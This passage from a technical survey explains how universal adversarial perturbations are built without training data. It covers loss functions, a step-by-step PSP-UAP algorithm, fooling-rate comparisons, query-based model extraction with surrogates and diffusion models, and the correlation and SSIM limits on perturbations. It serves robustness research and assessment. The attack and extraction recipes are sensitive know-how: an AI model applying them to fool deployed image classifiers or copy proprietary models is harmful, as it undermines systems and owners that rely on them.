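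A PGD perturbation made for a single photograph gave the opposite result. When it was added to the photograph, the label changed, but the logits still followed those of the photograph. The network responded to the perturbation alone as it would to noise. Such a perturbation works only in combination with its image, so an attacker usually can't reuse it on another. A universal perturbation has its own pattern, so an attacker can build one without the image.

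If photographs are only background noise, any photographs should work for making a universal perturbation. Zhang and colleagues made targeted perturbations with images from ImageNet, MS-COCO, Pascal VOC and Places365, and found only small differences in success. Against VGG-16, the perturbations made with Pascal VOC changed 92.2% of ImageNet labels and those made with Places365 changed 92.1%. White images and Gaussian noise worked less well, so photographs do not literally act as noise, and their structure matters even though what they show matters little.

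### Why most images end up with the same few labels

Universal perturbations tend to push images toward one wrong class, even when the attack doesn't target a class. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) made an untargeted perturbation that fooled VGG-16 on 97.4% of images. The network classified 90.1% of all the images as "brain coral".

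Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had suggested that such dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, so that a perturbation in almost any direction is likely to move an image into one of them. Two results in the 2021 paper are evidence against this. Random noise strong enough to change 42.7% of the labels changed only 50 of the 50,000 to brain coral. And perturbations made using images from a single class produced different dominant labels depending on the class, although the network and its regions stayed the same.

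The explanation in terms of features fits the results better. The classes with the highest logits for δ alone were almost the same as those with the highest average logits for the perturbed images. The network's response to a perturbed image resembled its response to the original photograph in the first few layers and its response to δ in most later layers.

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found the same progression with a different measure. They turned each layer's activations into probabilities p_k with a softmax and computed the entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, which is low when a few neurons account for most of the activation. In early layers, clean and perturbed images had similar entropy. In deep layers the entropy of perturbed images was clearly lower and close to that of the perturbation alone.

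These experiments used perturbations made with real images, so they only indirectly support the explanation for data-free attacks. The 2021 paper reports similar behaviour for GD-UAP, with somewhat weaker dominance in the last few layers.

The perturbation δ also fails to dominate some images, and these failures are not random. Two perturbations made in separate runs on VGG-16 left 1,282 and 1,307 of the 50,000 images with their original labels. If the failures were independent, about 34 images would appear in both groups, but 1,028 did. These images tended to contain strong edges and repeated patterns, which may be harder for the texture of δ to override. A high fooling rate may therefore overstate the danger to a system that mostly processes such images.

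### Later objectives

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Prior Driven Uncertainty Approximation*, instead tried to make the model as uncertain as possible. Their method, PD-UA, estimates the uncertainty from repeated random draws (Monte Carlo sampling) and changes δ to increase it. It also adds a texture pattern as prior knowledge, because texture strongly affects these networks. Without such a prior, PD-UA fooled VGG-16 on 53.1% of images and ResNet-152 on 53.5%, against 45.5% and 29.8% for GD-UAP. Adding the prior raised PD-UA's rate on VGG-16 to 70.7% but lowered it on ResNet-152 to 46.4%, while GD-UAP with a prior reached 63.1% and 37.3%.

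Cosine-UAP, which the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues introduced, ignores the inner layers and works on the output. It minimises

L(δ) = k(x)·k(x + δ) / ( ‖k(x)‖ · ‖k(x + δ)‖ )

where k(x) is the list of logits for the input x. This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Suppose an input has logits of 3, 1 and 0. A perturbation that doubled them to 6, 2 and 0 would leave the cosine at 1, and the label would stay the same. One that turned them into 1, 3 and 0 would lower the cosine to 0.6 and change the label. The loss needs no class labels because the network's own output for x serves as the reference.

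It does need an x, however. For the data-free version, Zhang and colleagues drew artificial "jigsaw" images, made of smooth coloured patches of varying sizes. They reasoned that a stand-in should be locally smooth, as photographs are, and should mix coarse and fine detail. A comparison of stand-ins on five networks supports them:

| Stand-in input | Average fooling rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 61.4 |
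| Flat images | 62.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 67.9 |
| Jigsaw images, one patch frequency | 79.4 |
| Jigsaw images, varying frequency | 84.1 |

The loss was the same throughout, so the 23-point difference between the first row and the last comes entirely from the input. With jigsaw images, the method slightly exceeded the 82.5% fooling rate that the original universal perturbation reached with training images. But 32 real images still worked better than any number of jigsaws, fooling ResNet-50 and the two VGG networks more than 91% of the time.

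The perturbation's effectiveness also depends on the size of the input. One made on VGG-16 for 224 × 224-pixel images had a fooling rate of 89.5% at that size but 54.1% at 168 × 168. Randomly resizing δ during the optimisation raised the rate at 168 × 168 to 64.3% but lowered the rate at the original size by three percentage points.

The fifth method, TRM-UAP, returns to the inner layers. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *TRM-UAP*, split the output of each convolution layer, before ReLU, into a positive part C⁺ and a negative part C⁻. They maximise

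Σ_{i ≤ p} log ‖C_i⁺(z + δ)‖₂ − α · Σ_{i ≤ q} log ‖C_i⁻(z + δ)‖₂

The first sum rewards strong positive responses, as in GD-UAP, and the second penalises strong negative ones. ReLU turns every negative response into zero, so GD-UAP's loss does not change when one of them moves slightly closer to zero, and its gradient does not directly push the response upward. The second sum adds that push, and once a response crosses zero, the first sum makes it larger. On ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, adding the second sum raised the fooling rate by roughly 8 to 18 points.

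The limits p and q restrict the sums to the early layers. Early filters respond to general patterns, such as edges, that different networks share, while later filters are more specific to one network. For ResNet-152, the best settings used only the first 30% of the convolution layers for the positive sum and the first 20% for the negative. Extending p to all the layers and dropping the second sum gives GD-UAP. The stand-ins are noise and jigsaw images, used in order from simple to complex because the optimisation has difficulty converging if the complex ones come first.

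The choice of layers also affects the dominant label. VGG-16 classified a perturbation made from the first 80% of the layers as "theatre curtain", which was also the most common label for photographs perturbed with it. It classified a perturbation made from only the last 20% of the layers as "obelisk", but the most common label for photographs perturbed with that one was "brass". This suggests that δ must dominate the early layers for its own features to determine the label.

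TRM-UAP had an average fooling rate of 86.4% on five networks, against 84.1% for Cosine-UAP. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Liu and colleagues copied the Cosine-UAP figures from the earlier paper and tuned α, p and q separately for each network. They reran GD-UAP in their own software and obtained 90.0% on VGG-16, where Mopuri and colleagues had reported 63.1%, and 45.9% on GoogLeNet, where the original figure was 71.4%. These differences of more than 25 points between two runs of the same method are far larger than the 2.3-point gap between TRM-UAP and Cosine-UAP, so fooling rates are comparable only within a single experiment.

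### Other tasks and newer networks

GD-UAP's loss contains no class label, so Mopuri and colleagues could apply it unchanged to networks that do not classify whole images, such as semantic segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. These networks are usually scored by mean IoU, the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes. With only the data range, GD-UAP lowered this score from 46.2 to 10.4 on an AlexNet-based network and from 74.9 to 58.7 on a ResNet-101-based one. Random noise lowered both scores by less than two points.

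Using real images did not always make the attack stronger. On one VGG-based network, the perturbation made with all the training images changed the output less than the one made with no data. About 65% of the pixels in those images belonged to the background class, so the perturbation was mostly optimised to disturb the background. A perturbation made with only the 2,833 images that were less than half background was the strongest of all on that network.

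The trade-off was different in networks that estimate how far away each point in a street scene is. A perturbation made with the data range spoiled the estimate for more pixels, while one made with real images caused fewer but much larger errors and made some nearby objects vanish from the depth map. Which attack ranks as stronger therefore depends on the error measure used.

Some of this vulnerability can be exploited without optimisation. In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues designed a plain checkerboard pattern without using the model or any data, then added it to ImageNet photographs. With a budget of 0.1, about two and a half times the usual one, it reduced the average accuracy of eight networks to 25.3%. A similar attack lowered the mean IoU of DeepLabV3, a segmentation network, from 67.4 to 20.3. *Texture Re-scalable* (2024) reports that optimised perturbations also have considerably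 higher fooling rates when the attacker optimises a small texture and tiles it over the whole image, both with and without data.

Most of the classifiers in these experiments date from 2012 to 2016, and nearly all are convolutional. Lee and colleagues' 2025 method, PSP-UAP, takes its stand-in images from the perturbation as it develops. They also tested newer designs such as DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v3, but these are convolutional too.

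Fooling rates from such networks do not reliably predict how a vision transformer will respond. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates them through a mechanism called attention, with few or no convolution layers. *Fast Feature Fool*, GD-UAP and TRM-UAP all define their loss over convolution layers, so an attacker would first have to choose which of the transformer's internal values to use instead. Cosine-UAP needs only an output vector and its gradient, so it can run unchanged on a transformer, or on the part of a vision–language model that turns a picture into a list of features, but how well it works there has to be measured.

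An assessor can run Cosine-UAP with jigsaw images on a classifier of any design and compare the result with random noise and a checkerboard at the same budget. If the optimised perturbation does no better than those two, the model may be robust, or the attack may be poorly suited to it. A second run with a few dozen real photographs helps distinguish between these explanations.

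## Generating substitute data from the model itself

An attacker can compute a universal perturbation from noise or jigsaw images instead of photographs, but real photographs work better. The training images shaped the model's weights, so an attacker who has the weights can try to generate better substitutes from the model itself. An attacker without the weights can use the model's outputs to train a surrogate and then attack the surrogate.

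### Class impressions

Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, start with random noise and change it until the network confidently assigns it to a chosen class. They call the result a class impression. For class c it is

CI_c = argmax over x of S_c(x)

where S_c is the logit of that class. The calculation resembles a targeted attack without a budget, because there is no original image to stay close to.

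They maximise a class's logit rather than its softmax probability because the probability can rise just because the other logits fall. With logits of 3, 1 and 0, the first class has a probability of about 0.84. If the other two logits fall to −1 and −2, its probability rises to about 0.98, although the image contains no more evidence for that class.

During the optimisation they slightly rotate, rescale, crop and recolour the image and add weak noise, to make the impression robust to small changes. They stop when the class's probability reaches a value drawn at random between 0.55 and 0.99, which gives a mix of easy and difficult images. Different starting noise leads to different impressions, and they generate ten for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to match the ten photographs per class in the original universal attack.

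The 10,000 impressions then serve as training images for a second network, a generator, which turns ten random numbers into a perturbation v. Its last layer produces values between −1 and 1 and multiplies them by 10, so v always stays within a budget of 10/255. The generator's training minimises

L = −log(1 − P_c(x + v)) − Σ d( f(x + v_i), f(x + v_j) )

where c is the network's label for the impression x, P_c is the probability of that label, and d is the cosine distance between the network's outputs for two different perturbations of the same impression. The first term is largest for impressions that the network still recognises: one with a probability of 0.95 contributes 3.0, and one with 0.5 contributes 0.7. The second term stops the generator from producing the same perturbation every time.

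Across six ImageNet networks, the perturbations had an average fooling rate of 77.0%, compared with 56.6% for *Fast Feature Fool* and 84.7% for the original attack with training images. (The paper gives 76.4% because one table lists the wrong figure for VGG-19.) The gain over *Fast Feature Fool* was largest on ResNet-152, where the rate rose from 29.8% to 60.7%. A generator trained against three networks at once fooled the other three on 68.5% of images, compared with 52% to 61% for generators trained against a single network.

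The method has two drawbacks. Liu and colleagues point out that the number of impressions grows with the number of classes. Lee and colleagues add that the impressions fit their source network too closely, so the perturbations transfer poorly to other networks. *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (2021) uses a related kind of synthetic image to train a similar generator, but for small networks with 32 × 32 inputs.

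### PSP-UAP: using the perturbation as the image

PSP-UAP, the method of Lee and colleagues, draws its substitute images from the universal perturbation itself, so it needs no separate stage for making them. This works because the network responds to a universal perturbation as it would to a picture. DenseNet-121 classified one unfinished perturbation as "safe", but it classified smaller regions of the same perturbation as "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". One perturbation can therefore supply many varied substitutes.

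The attacker needs the network's weights, a budget ε and a learning rate η. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Fill δ with random values between −ε and ε. Set the step counter t and the failure counter F to zero.
2. Repeat the steps below while t is less than 10,000 and F is below a limit F_max. Add 1 to t each time.
3. Draw a set of random noise images z.
4. Add the current perturbation to the noise, giving x = z + δ. Lee and colleagues call this the pseudo-semantic prior.
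5. Crop ten random regions of x and resize each to the full image size. These are the samples x₁ to x₁₀.
6. Choose a transformation T at random for each sample: rotate it by up to 6 degrees, scale it by a factor between 0.8 and 4, or cut it into 2 × 2 blocks and shuffle them.
7. Run each sample through the network with and without δ added, and give it a weight w_n that is high if δ barely changes the output.
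8. Compute the loss from the weights and the activations of the chosen convolution layers, then backpropagate it to δ.
9. Update δ, and clip every value to the range from −ε to ε.
10. Check how many values have reached the limit, and rescale δ if it is saturated, as in GD-UAP.
11. Every H steps, measure the fooling rate. If it is not the best so far, add 1 to F.
12. When the loop ends, return δ.

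The noise in step 3 follows TRM-UAP's schedule. *Supplementary Material for “TRM-UAP”* (2023) gives the standard deviation at step t as σ₀ + γ·⌊t/t₀⌋, so it rises by γ every t₀ steps.

The perturbation has two roles in step 7. Each sample already contains an enlarged piece of δ, which acts as the picture, and the attack adds the whole of δ on top. The weight is

w_n = 1 / D(P‖Q), with D(P‖Q) = Σ_k P_k log(P_k / Q_k)

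where P and Q are the class probabilities before and after the addition. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose there are two classes and P is (0.8, 0.2). If δ changes the probabilities to (0.2, 0.8), D is 0.83 and the weight is 1.2. If it only changes them to (0.7, 0.3), D is 0.026 and the weight is about 39. The second sample is still hard to fool, so it counts 32 times as much.

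Before computing P and Q, the method divides the logits by a temperature τ. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even.

Anyone who implements the printed version has to correct three slips. The loss in step 8 is

L = −E Σ_n Σ_i log( w_n · ‖A_i(T(x_n + δ))‖₂ )

where A_i is the list of activations in layer i. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so w_n becomes a separate term, log w_n. If the weight is a fixed number during the step, it has no effect on the gradient. The code presumably multiplies the logarithm by w_n instead, since the weighting did change the results in the experiments. The printed update also adds the gradient of L to δ, which would weaken the activations, because L has a minus sign in front. And the saturation test rescales δ when the rate is above the threshold, while GD-UAP and TRM-UAP do so when it is below.

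On ResNet-152, the cropped samples worked better than plain noise, and the weights and transformations each improved the result further. Whether the transformations help depends on the samples. When Lee and colleagues applied them to the plain noise in GD-UAP and TRM-UAP, the fooling rates fell. Cropping helped less on AlexNet, and weighting alone lowered some fooling rates for perturbations made on VGG-19 and Inception-v3.

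### How the methods compare

Lee and colleagues compare data-free methods on the ImageNet validation images with a budget of 10/255. The table below gives fooling rates, in percent, for an attacker who has the attacked network's weights. The averages come from the unrounded rates. The table also includes a method not yet described, AT-UAP, which combines attacks on single images with a universal attack. Its data-free version, AT-UAP-U, uses random noise in place of the images.

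| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP | 85.2 | 90.0 | 87.3 | 46.0 | 45.9 | 70.88 |
| Class impressions | 89.0 | 71.6 | 72.8 | 60.7 | 75.3 | 73.89 |
| Cosine-UAP | 91.1 | 89.5 | 86.8 | 65.4 | 87.6 | 84.05 |
| TRM-UAP | 93.5 | 94.3 | 91.4 | 67.5 | 85.3 | 86.39 |
| AT-UAP-U | 96.7 | 94.5 | 92.9 | 73.2 | 82.6 | 87.95 |
| PSP-UAP | 91.8 | 96.3 | 94.7 | 85.7 | 81.4 | 89.95 |

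PSP-UAP ranks first only when ResNet-152 is included. Without that network, AT-UAP-U would lead with an average of 91.7%, followed by TRM-UAP at 91.1% and PSP-UAP at 91.0%. The rows also come from different experiments. The GD-UAP figures are from the rerun by Liu and colleagues, while the class-impression figures date from 2018 and use CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, as the first network. The table omits some newer work, such as *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*.

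Real images still help when the attacker has the target network's weights. SGA-UAP, which uses ImageNet images, fooled ResNet-152 on 94.04% of images, compared with 85.65% for PSP-UAP. But the PSP-UAP perturbation made on ResNet-152 did better on all four other networks. For example, it fooled GoogLeNet on 76.0% of images, compared with 64.1% for SGA-UAP.

The published transfer averages include the network on which the attacker made the perturbation, so they mix results on that network with transfer to others. For perturbations made on ResNet-152, the averages are 79.3% for PSP-UAP and 74.1% for SGA-UAP. Excluding ResNet-152 lowers them to 77.7% and 69.1%, which widens the gap from 5.2 to 8.6 percentage points. The next table makes the same exclusion for all five networks, so each figure averages the four networks whose weights the attacker did not use.

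| Perturbation made on | AT-UAP-U | TRM-UAP | PSP-UAP | SGA-UAP (real images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61.3 | 44.3 | 66.5 | 53.2 |
| VGG-16 | 56.6 | 63.1 | 70.5 | 62.0 |
| VGG-19 | 63.7 | 57.4 | 67.4 | 63.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 55.4 | 65.4 | 77.7 | 69.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 59.6 | 69.6 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| Average | 59.3 | 60.0 | 70.4 | 63.9 |

PSP-UAP has a much clearer lead here than in the first table. It is more than ten points ahead of the other data-free methods on average, and the only method that beats it in any row is SGA-UAP, on GoogLeNet.

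The results on newer convolutional networks are less reliable. On MobileNet-v3, with a budget of 10/255, PSP-UAP fooled the network on 90.4% of images and TRM-UAP on 73.1%. But with a smaller budget of 8/255, TRM-UAP reached 79.7%, and the two methods were practically level. Any perturbation within 8/255 is also within 10/255, so the 73.1% figure must understate what TRM-UAP can achieve at the larger budget by at least 6.6 points.

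Lee and colleagues also tried PSP-UAP on DeiT3, a vision transformer. The perturbation they made using DeiT3's weights changed only 9.5% of the model's predicted labels. This is weak evidence that DeiT3 is robust, because PSP-UAP's loss comes from methods for convolutional networks.

### When the attacker sees only the model's answers

An attacker without the target model's weights cannot make class impressions or run PSP-UAP directly on it. They can instead send the model artificial images and use its outputs to train a surrogate whose gradients they can compute.

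Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DaST*, do this with two networks that they train together. A generator G turns random noise into images. The attacker sends each image to the target T and trains the surrogate D to give the same answer. The generator's goal is to find images on which T and D disagree, because those show the surrogate what it has yet to learn. Its loss is

L_G = exp(−d(T, D)) + 0.2 · L_C

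where d measures the difference between the two outputs. The first term falls as the disagreement grows. L_C is there because a generator without real images may produce only a few classes. The attacker asks G for an image of a particular class, and L_C penalises it if the image does not belong to that class. Judging this by the target's answer would require the target's gradient, so the attacker uses the surrogate's answer instead. G also has a separate branch for each class.

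On MNIST, attacks computed on the surrogate transferred well if the target returned probabilities. The basic iterative method changed the target's label on 96.4% of images, compared with 85.7% when Zhou and colleagues used an ordinary network trained on MNIST as the surrogate. If the target returned only labels, the rate fell to 64.6%. The perturbations were large, with an average L2 size of 4.8, which is a typical change of 0.17 in each of the 784 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhou and colleagues also attacked an MNIST model on Microsoft's Azure platform, and the model misclassified 98.35% of the perturbed images.

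*MAZE* (2020) also trains a generator to find disagreements, but it estimates the target's gradient from extra queries. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, recover logits from the probabilities first. This is possible because

log P_c = S_c − log Σ_k exp(S_k)

and the last term is the same for every class, so the logarithms of the probabilities give the logits up to a shared constant. Their copy reached 99% of the target's accuracy on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, with 2 million queries. On CIFAR-10 it reached 92% with 20 million.

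CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the attacker's 20 million queries amount to 400 for each image they lacked. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of such attacks, reports that most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, while data-free attacks with millions of queries used at least 100 per training image. Twenty million queries would also be enough for about 3,255 complete gradient estimates, each for a single CIFAR-10 image. Training a surrogate is a better use of queries only if the attacker wants to perturb many images, since the surrogate can then supply gradients without further queries.

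Newer attacks need far fewer queries because they use diffusion models, which can already generate realistic images. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reports that 10,000 queries gave results comparable to those of attacks that used millions. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) describes a version for targets that return only labels. *DiMEx* (2026) searches a diffusion model's internal codes for ones that produce useful images, typically with fewer than 100,000 queries. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), data-free extraction has also spread beyond image models.

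These attackers have no images from the target's training set, but the diffusion model was trained on a large collection of real pictures. If the target classifies everyday photographs, that collection probably contains many similar ones. The low query counts may not hold for a target that classifies, say, an unusual type of medical scan.

### Checking a data-free claim for hidden data

A method can compute every gradient without real images and still use real images to choose its settings or decide when to stop. The table shows where each method could depend on them.

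| Method | Inputs for the gradient | Choice of settings | Images for the stopping test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP | δ alone, or δ with noise | The same for every task | 1,000 photographs from an unrelated dataset |
| Class impressions | Images made from the weights | Size of the generator's input compared by success rate | No test described |
| TRM-UAP | Noise and jigsaw images | Separate for each network | An unnamed "surrogate dataset" |
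| PSP-UAP | Noise and parts of δ | ImageNet training images; partly separate for each network | Not stated |
| DaST | Generated images | One weight for the label term | Not stated |

Lee and colleagues used 1,000 random images from the ImageNet training set to choose the transformation settings and the number of crops, which an attacker without that set could not do. But these settings seem to matter little. Performance was stable across most values, apart from extreme scaling, and even a single crop per step beat the other data-free methods on the validation images.

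They also set the temperature separately for each network: 1 for AlexNet, 3 for ResNet-152, and 5 for GoogLeNet and the two VGG networks. When they used 4 for every network, the average fooling rate in the first table fell only from 89.95% to 89.5%, and the average transfer rate from 70.4% to 69.0%. Both would still be the highest among the data-free methods. The largest drop was 6.4 points, when the VGG-16 perturbation was applied to GoogLeNet. Because 4 lies within the range they had searched, an attacker would still have to guess a reasonable temperature, but would not have to tune it for each network.

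The share of convolution layers included in the loss is harder to judge. It ranges from 20% for Inception-v3 to 100% for AlexNet and the VGG networks. Lee and colleagues plot its effect on each network but do not report full results with the same share for all of them.

The main gap in the published account is the stopping test. PSP-UAP follows TRM-UAP's procedure, and neither paper specifies which images it uses to measure the fooling rate during training. The code page for TRM-UAP, *Truncated Ratio Maximization UAP*, lists the ImageNet validation set as the data to download, and its example training command sets ImageNet as the validation dataset. That dataset could be for the stopping test, the final evaluation or both. If the same images were used for both, the published fooling rates would be somewhat too high.

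The effect may be small. In PSP-UAP's printed algorithm, the test only determines when to stop, and the algorithm returns the latest δ even if an earlier one did better. GD-UAP also shows that an attacker can run such a test with unrelated photographs. An assessor can measure the effect by running the attack three times from the same random start: once testing on ImageNet images, once testing on photographs from another dataset, and once for a fixed number of steps with no test. Any advantage of the first run over the other two comes from the hidden data.

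Researchers also disagree on which artificial images are acceptable. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) objects that the rival method DFMS-HL is not truly data-free because it uses computer-drawn shapes on coloured backgrounds. The jigsaw images in Cosine-UAP and TRM-UAP would also count as data by that standard, but not under the definition used here, because they do not come from the task.

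An attacker without the training data can still benefit from it if the network used to make the perturbation, the surrogate, was trained on the same data as the target. All five networks in the transfer table learned the same 1,000 classes from ImageNet. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, found such overlap in nearly all the transfer attacks they reviewed, and argue that it inflates the results. To avoid it, they collected about 2 million images from Flickr and Google and trained their own surrogates on some of them. With surrogates that recognised only one class each, the attacks lowered the accuracy of ImageNet networks by 11 to 21 percentage points on average. These results aren't directly comparable with the fooling rates above, because both the surrogates and the measure differ. But an assessor whose model has private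 training data and its own set of classes should expect less transfer than between networks trained on ImageNet, and should test with a surrogate that shares neither the data nor the classes.

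## What correlation and structural similarity measure

Khalid and colleagues limit TrISec's perturbations with two similarity measures instead of a budget ε. The correlation coefficient (CR) between the original and the perturbed image must be at least 0.95, and the structural similarity index (SSIM) must be at least 0.99. Both are full-reference measures, so computing them requires the clean original. A correlation of 0.95 allows much more noise than an SSIM of 0.99, although the two limits look alike.

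### Correlation between two images

The correlation coefficient is Pearson's, the same one that Zhang and colleagues used to compare lists of class scores. Here it compares the pixel values of the original image x and the perturbed image x′ = x + δ:

CR = cov(x, x′) / (σ_x · σ_x′)

The correlation (CR) between two images is computed by subtracting each image's mean from its pixels, multiplying the two results pixel by pixel, averaging the products and dividing by both images' standard deviations. CR between an image and its altered copy stays at 1 if the whole copy is brightened by the same amount or its contrast is halved, as long as no pixel reaches black or white.

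Two other quantities have similar names. *Cross-correlation* slides one image over the other and adds up the products of the overlapping pixels at every shift (u, v):

R(u, v) = Σ x(i, j) · x′(i + u, j + v)

Cross-correlation produces a map with one number per shift, and the position of its peak shows how far one picture has moved relative to the other. Khalid and colleagues write both "correlation coefficient" and "cross-correlation", but their limit applies to a single coefficient calculated without any shift. The *enhanced correlation coefficient* (ECC) is a tool for lining up two pictures. A program shifts, turns or stretches one until its Pearson correlation with the other is as high as possible.

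### How much noise a correlation of 0.95 allows

Suppose that δ is uncorrelated with the image, as random grain would be. The covariance of x and x + δ is then just σ_x², and the variance of x + δ is σ_x² + σ_δ². This gives

CR = σ_x² / ( σ_x · √(σ_x² + σ_δ²) ) = 1 / √(1 + σ_δ²/σ_x²)

Solving for the noise gives σ_δ/σ_x = √(1/CR² − 1). A CR limit of 0.95 therefore allows noise with a standard deviation of up to 33% of the image's, or about 20 grey levels for an image with a standard deviation of 60.

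Engineers often express the strength of noise as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared change per pixel. Doubling the noise lowers the PSNR by about 6 dB. The table applies both formulas to noise with a mean of zero.

| CR limit | Noise as a share of σ_x | Noise if σ_x = 60 (grey levels) | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 33% | 19.7 | 22.2 |
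| 0.99 | 14% | 8.5 | 29.5 |
| 0.999 | 4.5% | 2.7 | 39.6 |

A perturbation with a budget of 8/255 always has a PSNR of at least 30 dB, because no pixel changes by more than 8 levels. Uncorrelated noise that changes every pixel by the full 16/255 would still leave this image with a CR of 0.966. The usual attacks would therefore meet TrISec's correlation limit on such an image without adjustment.

The same limit allows less noise in a picture with less contrast. A sign photographed in fog might have a standard deviation of only 20 levels, so the noise could be at most 6.6 levels.

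Khalid and colleagues report a CR of 0.901 after TrISec's first iteration, which corresponds to noise at 48% of the image's standard deviation if the noise and the image are uncorrelated. Their FGSM perturbation at full strength gave a CR of 0.72, which corresponds to 96%. After 25,000 iterations, one of their stop signs still had visible noise despite a CR above 0.95, which they give as a reason for using a second measure.

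The formula fails if δ is related to the image. For example, a perturbation that moves every pixel halfway towards the mean makes the picture look washed out. For an image with a standard deviation of 60, the PSNR is 18.6 dB, worse than any value in the table, but CR is exactly 1.

### How SSIM works

Wang and colleagues introduced SSIM in 2004 as a measure of image quality. It compares two images in small windows and multiplies three terms in each:

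- brightness: l = (2μ_x μ_x′ + C₁) / (μ_x² + μ_x′² + C₁)
- contrast: c = (2σ_x σ_x′ + C₂) / (σ_x² + σ_x′² + C₂)
- structure: s = (σ_xx′ + C₃) / (σ_x σ_x′ + C₃)

Here μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation and σ_xx′ the covariance of the pixel values inside the window. The constants C₁ = (0.01 · L)², C₂ = (0.03 · L)² and C₃ = C₂/2 prevent division by numbers close to zero. L is the range of possible pixel values, and for L = 255 the constants are about 6.5, 58.5 and 29.3. According to *DSSIM* (2022), which adapts the index to scientific data, the inventors called their choice of constants "somewhat arbitrary" but found that it made little difference.

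The standard procedure is as follows:

1. Place an 11 × 11 window around a pixel. Give the pixels near its centre more weight, using a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels.
2. Compute the weighted means, standard deviations and covariance, and multiply l, c and s.
3. Repeat this for every pixel and average the results.

The average is 1 for identical images, and it can be negative if the patterns in the two images are opposite.

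*Understanding SSIM* (2020) points out that the structure term would be Pearson's correlation coefficient if C₃ were zero. SSIM therefore contains a local version of the correlation measure that TrISec also uses, plus two terms for changes that correlation misses.

Adding 30 grey levels to every pixel of an image shows the difference. Suppose the mean in each window is about 100 and no pixel reaches white. The covariance and standard deviations stay the same, so CR, c and s are all 1. The brightness term becomes

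l = (2 · 100 · 130 + 6.5) / (100² + 130² + 6.5) ≈ 0.967

and SSIM falls to 0.967. The image would pass the correlation limit with a perfect score and fail the limit of 0.99.

In a real photograph the mean differs from window to window. Adding the same 30 levels would give 0.69 in a dark window with a mean of 20 and 0.99 in a bright one with a mean of 200, because l depends mostly on the ratio of the two means. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) connects this to Weber's law, by which the smallest noticeable change in brightness is proportional to the brightness of the background. Near black the ratio becomes extreme. *Understanding SSIM* compares a black image with one at grey level 2, which looks almost the same, and the formula gives only 0.62, whereas comparing white with level 253 gives more than 0.9999.

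### SSIM as a local error measure

With C₃ = C₂/2, the contrast and structure terms combine into one:

c · s = (2σ_xx′ + C₂) / (σ_x² + σ_x′² + C₂)

If the perturbation does not change the mean of a window, the mean squared error in that window is σ_x² + σ_x′² − 2σ_xx′. Substituting this gives

SSIM = 1 − MSE / (σ_x² + σ_x′² + C₂)

Apart from changes in brightness, SSIM measures the squared error in each window divided by that window's contrast. PSNR uses the same squared error without dividing by contrast. *Understanding SSIM* cites earlier work with similar results and concludes that the case for SSIM as a model of human vision is weaker than many users assume.

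The formula makes it possible to compare TrISec's two limits directly. Consider a window with a standard deviation of 20 grey levels. This is lower than the 60 levels of the whole image, because much of an image's contrast lies between regions and not within them. Uncorrelated noise of 20 levels, which the correlation limit allows, would give an SSIM of

1 − 400 / (400 + 800 + 58.5) ≈ 0.68

To reach a structural similarity of 0.99, the noise could be no more than 2.9 levels, about a seventh of what the correlation limit allows. Smoother windows allow even less noise, which affects where an attacker can put it.

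### PASS, an earlier pairing of correlation and SSIM

Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016) combined a correlation coefficient with SSIM for adversarial images before TrISec did, in the perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS) introduced in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*. They argued that an attacked image may be slightly shifted or rotated and still look like a plausible view of the same scene, so a fair comparison should first undo the movement. For example, a face recognition system has to cope with small changes of viewpoint that its human operator would accept.

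The first stage looks for the 3 × 3 matrix H that best aligns the attacked image with the original. The matrix describes a homography, a transformation that can shift, rotate, scale or tilt a flat picture. If y is the attacked image after this transformation and a bar means that the image's mean has been subtracted, the task is to minimise

‖ x̄/‖x̄‖ − ȳ/‖ȳ‖ ‖

Both terms are vectors of length 1, so the square of this distance is 2 − 2r, where r is the Pearson correlation between x and y. The smallest distance therefore gives the highest correlation. Rozsa and colleagues preferred this to simple correlation because lighting and noise may differ between the two images. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the length removes differences in overall brightness and contrast.

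The second stage computes SSIM between the original and the aligned image:

PASS(x′, x) = SSIM(y, x)

In *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) convert both images to greyscale and align them with the software library OpenCV. The alignment stops after 100 iterations or at a tolerance of 0.01.

PASS uses correlation only to align the images, not to compute the score, while TrISec sets a separate limit on correlation. The perturbations from FGSM, PGD or TrISec do not move the image as a whole, so the best alignment should barely change it, and PASS should be close to ordinary SSIM.

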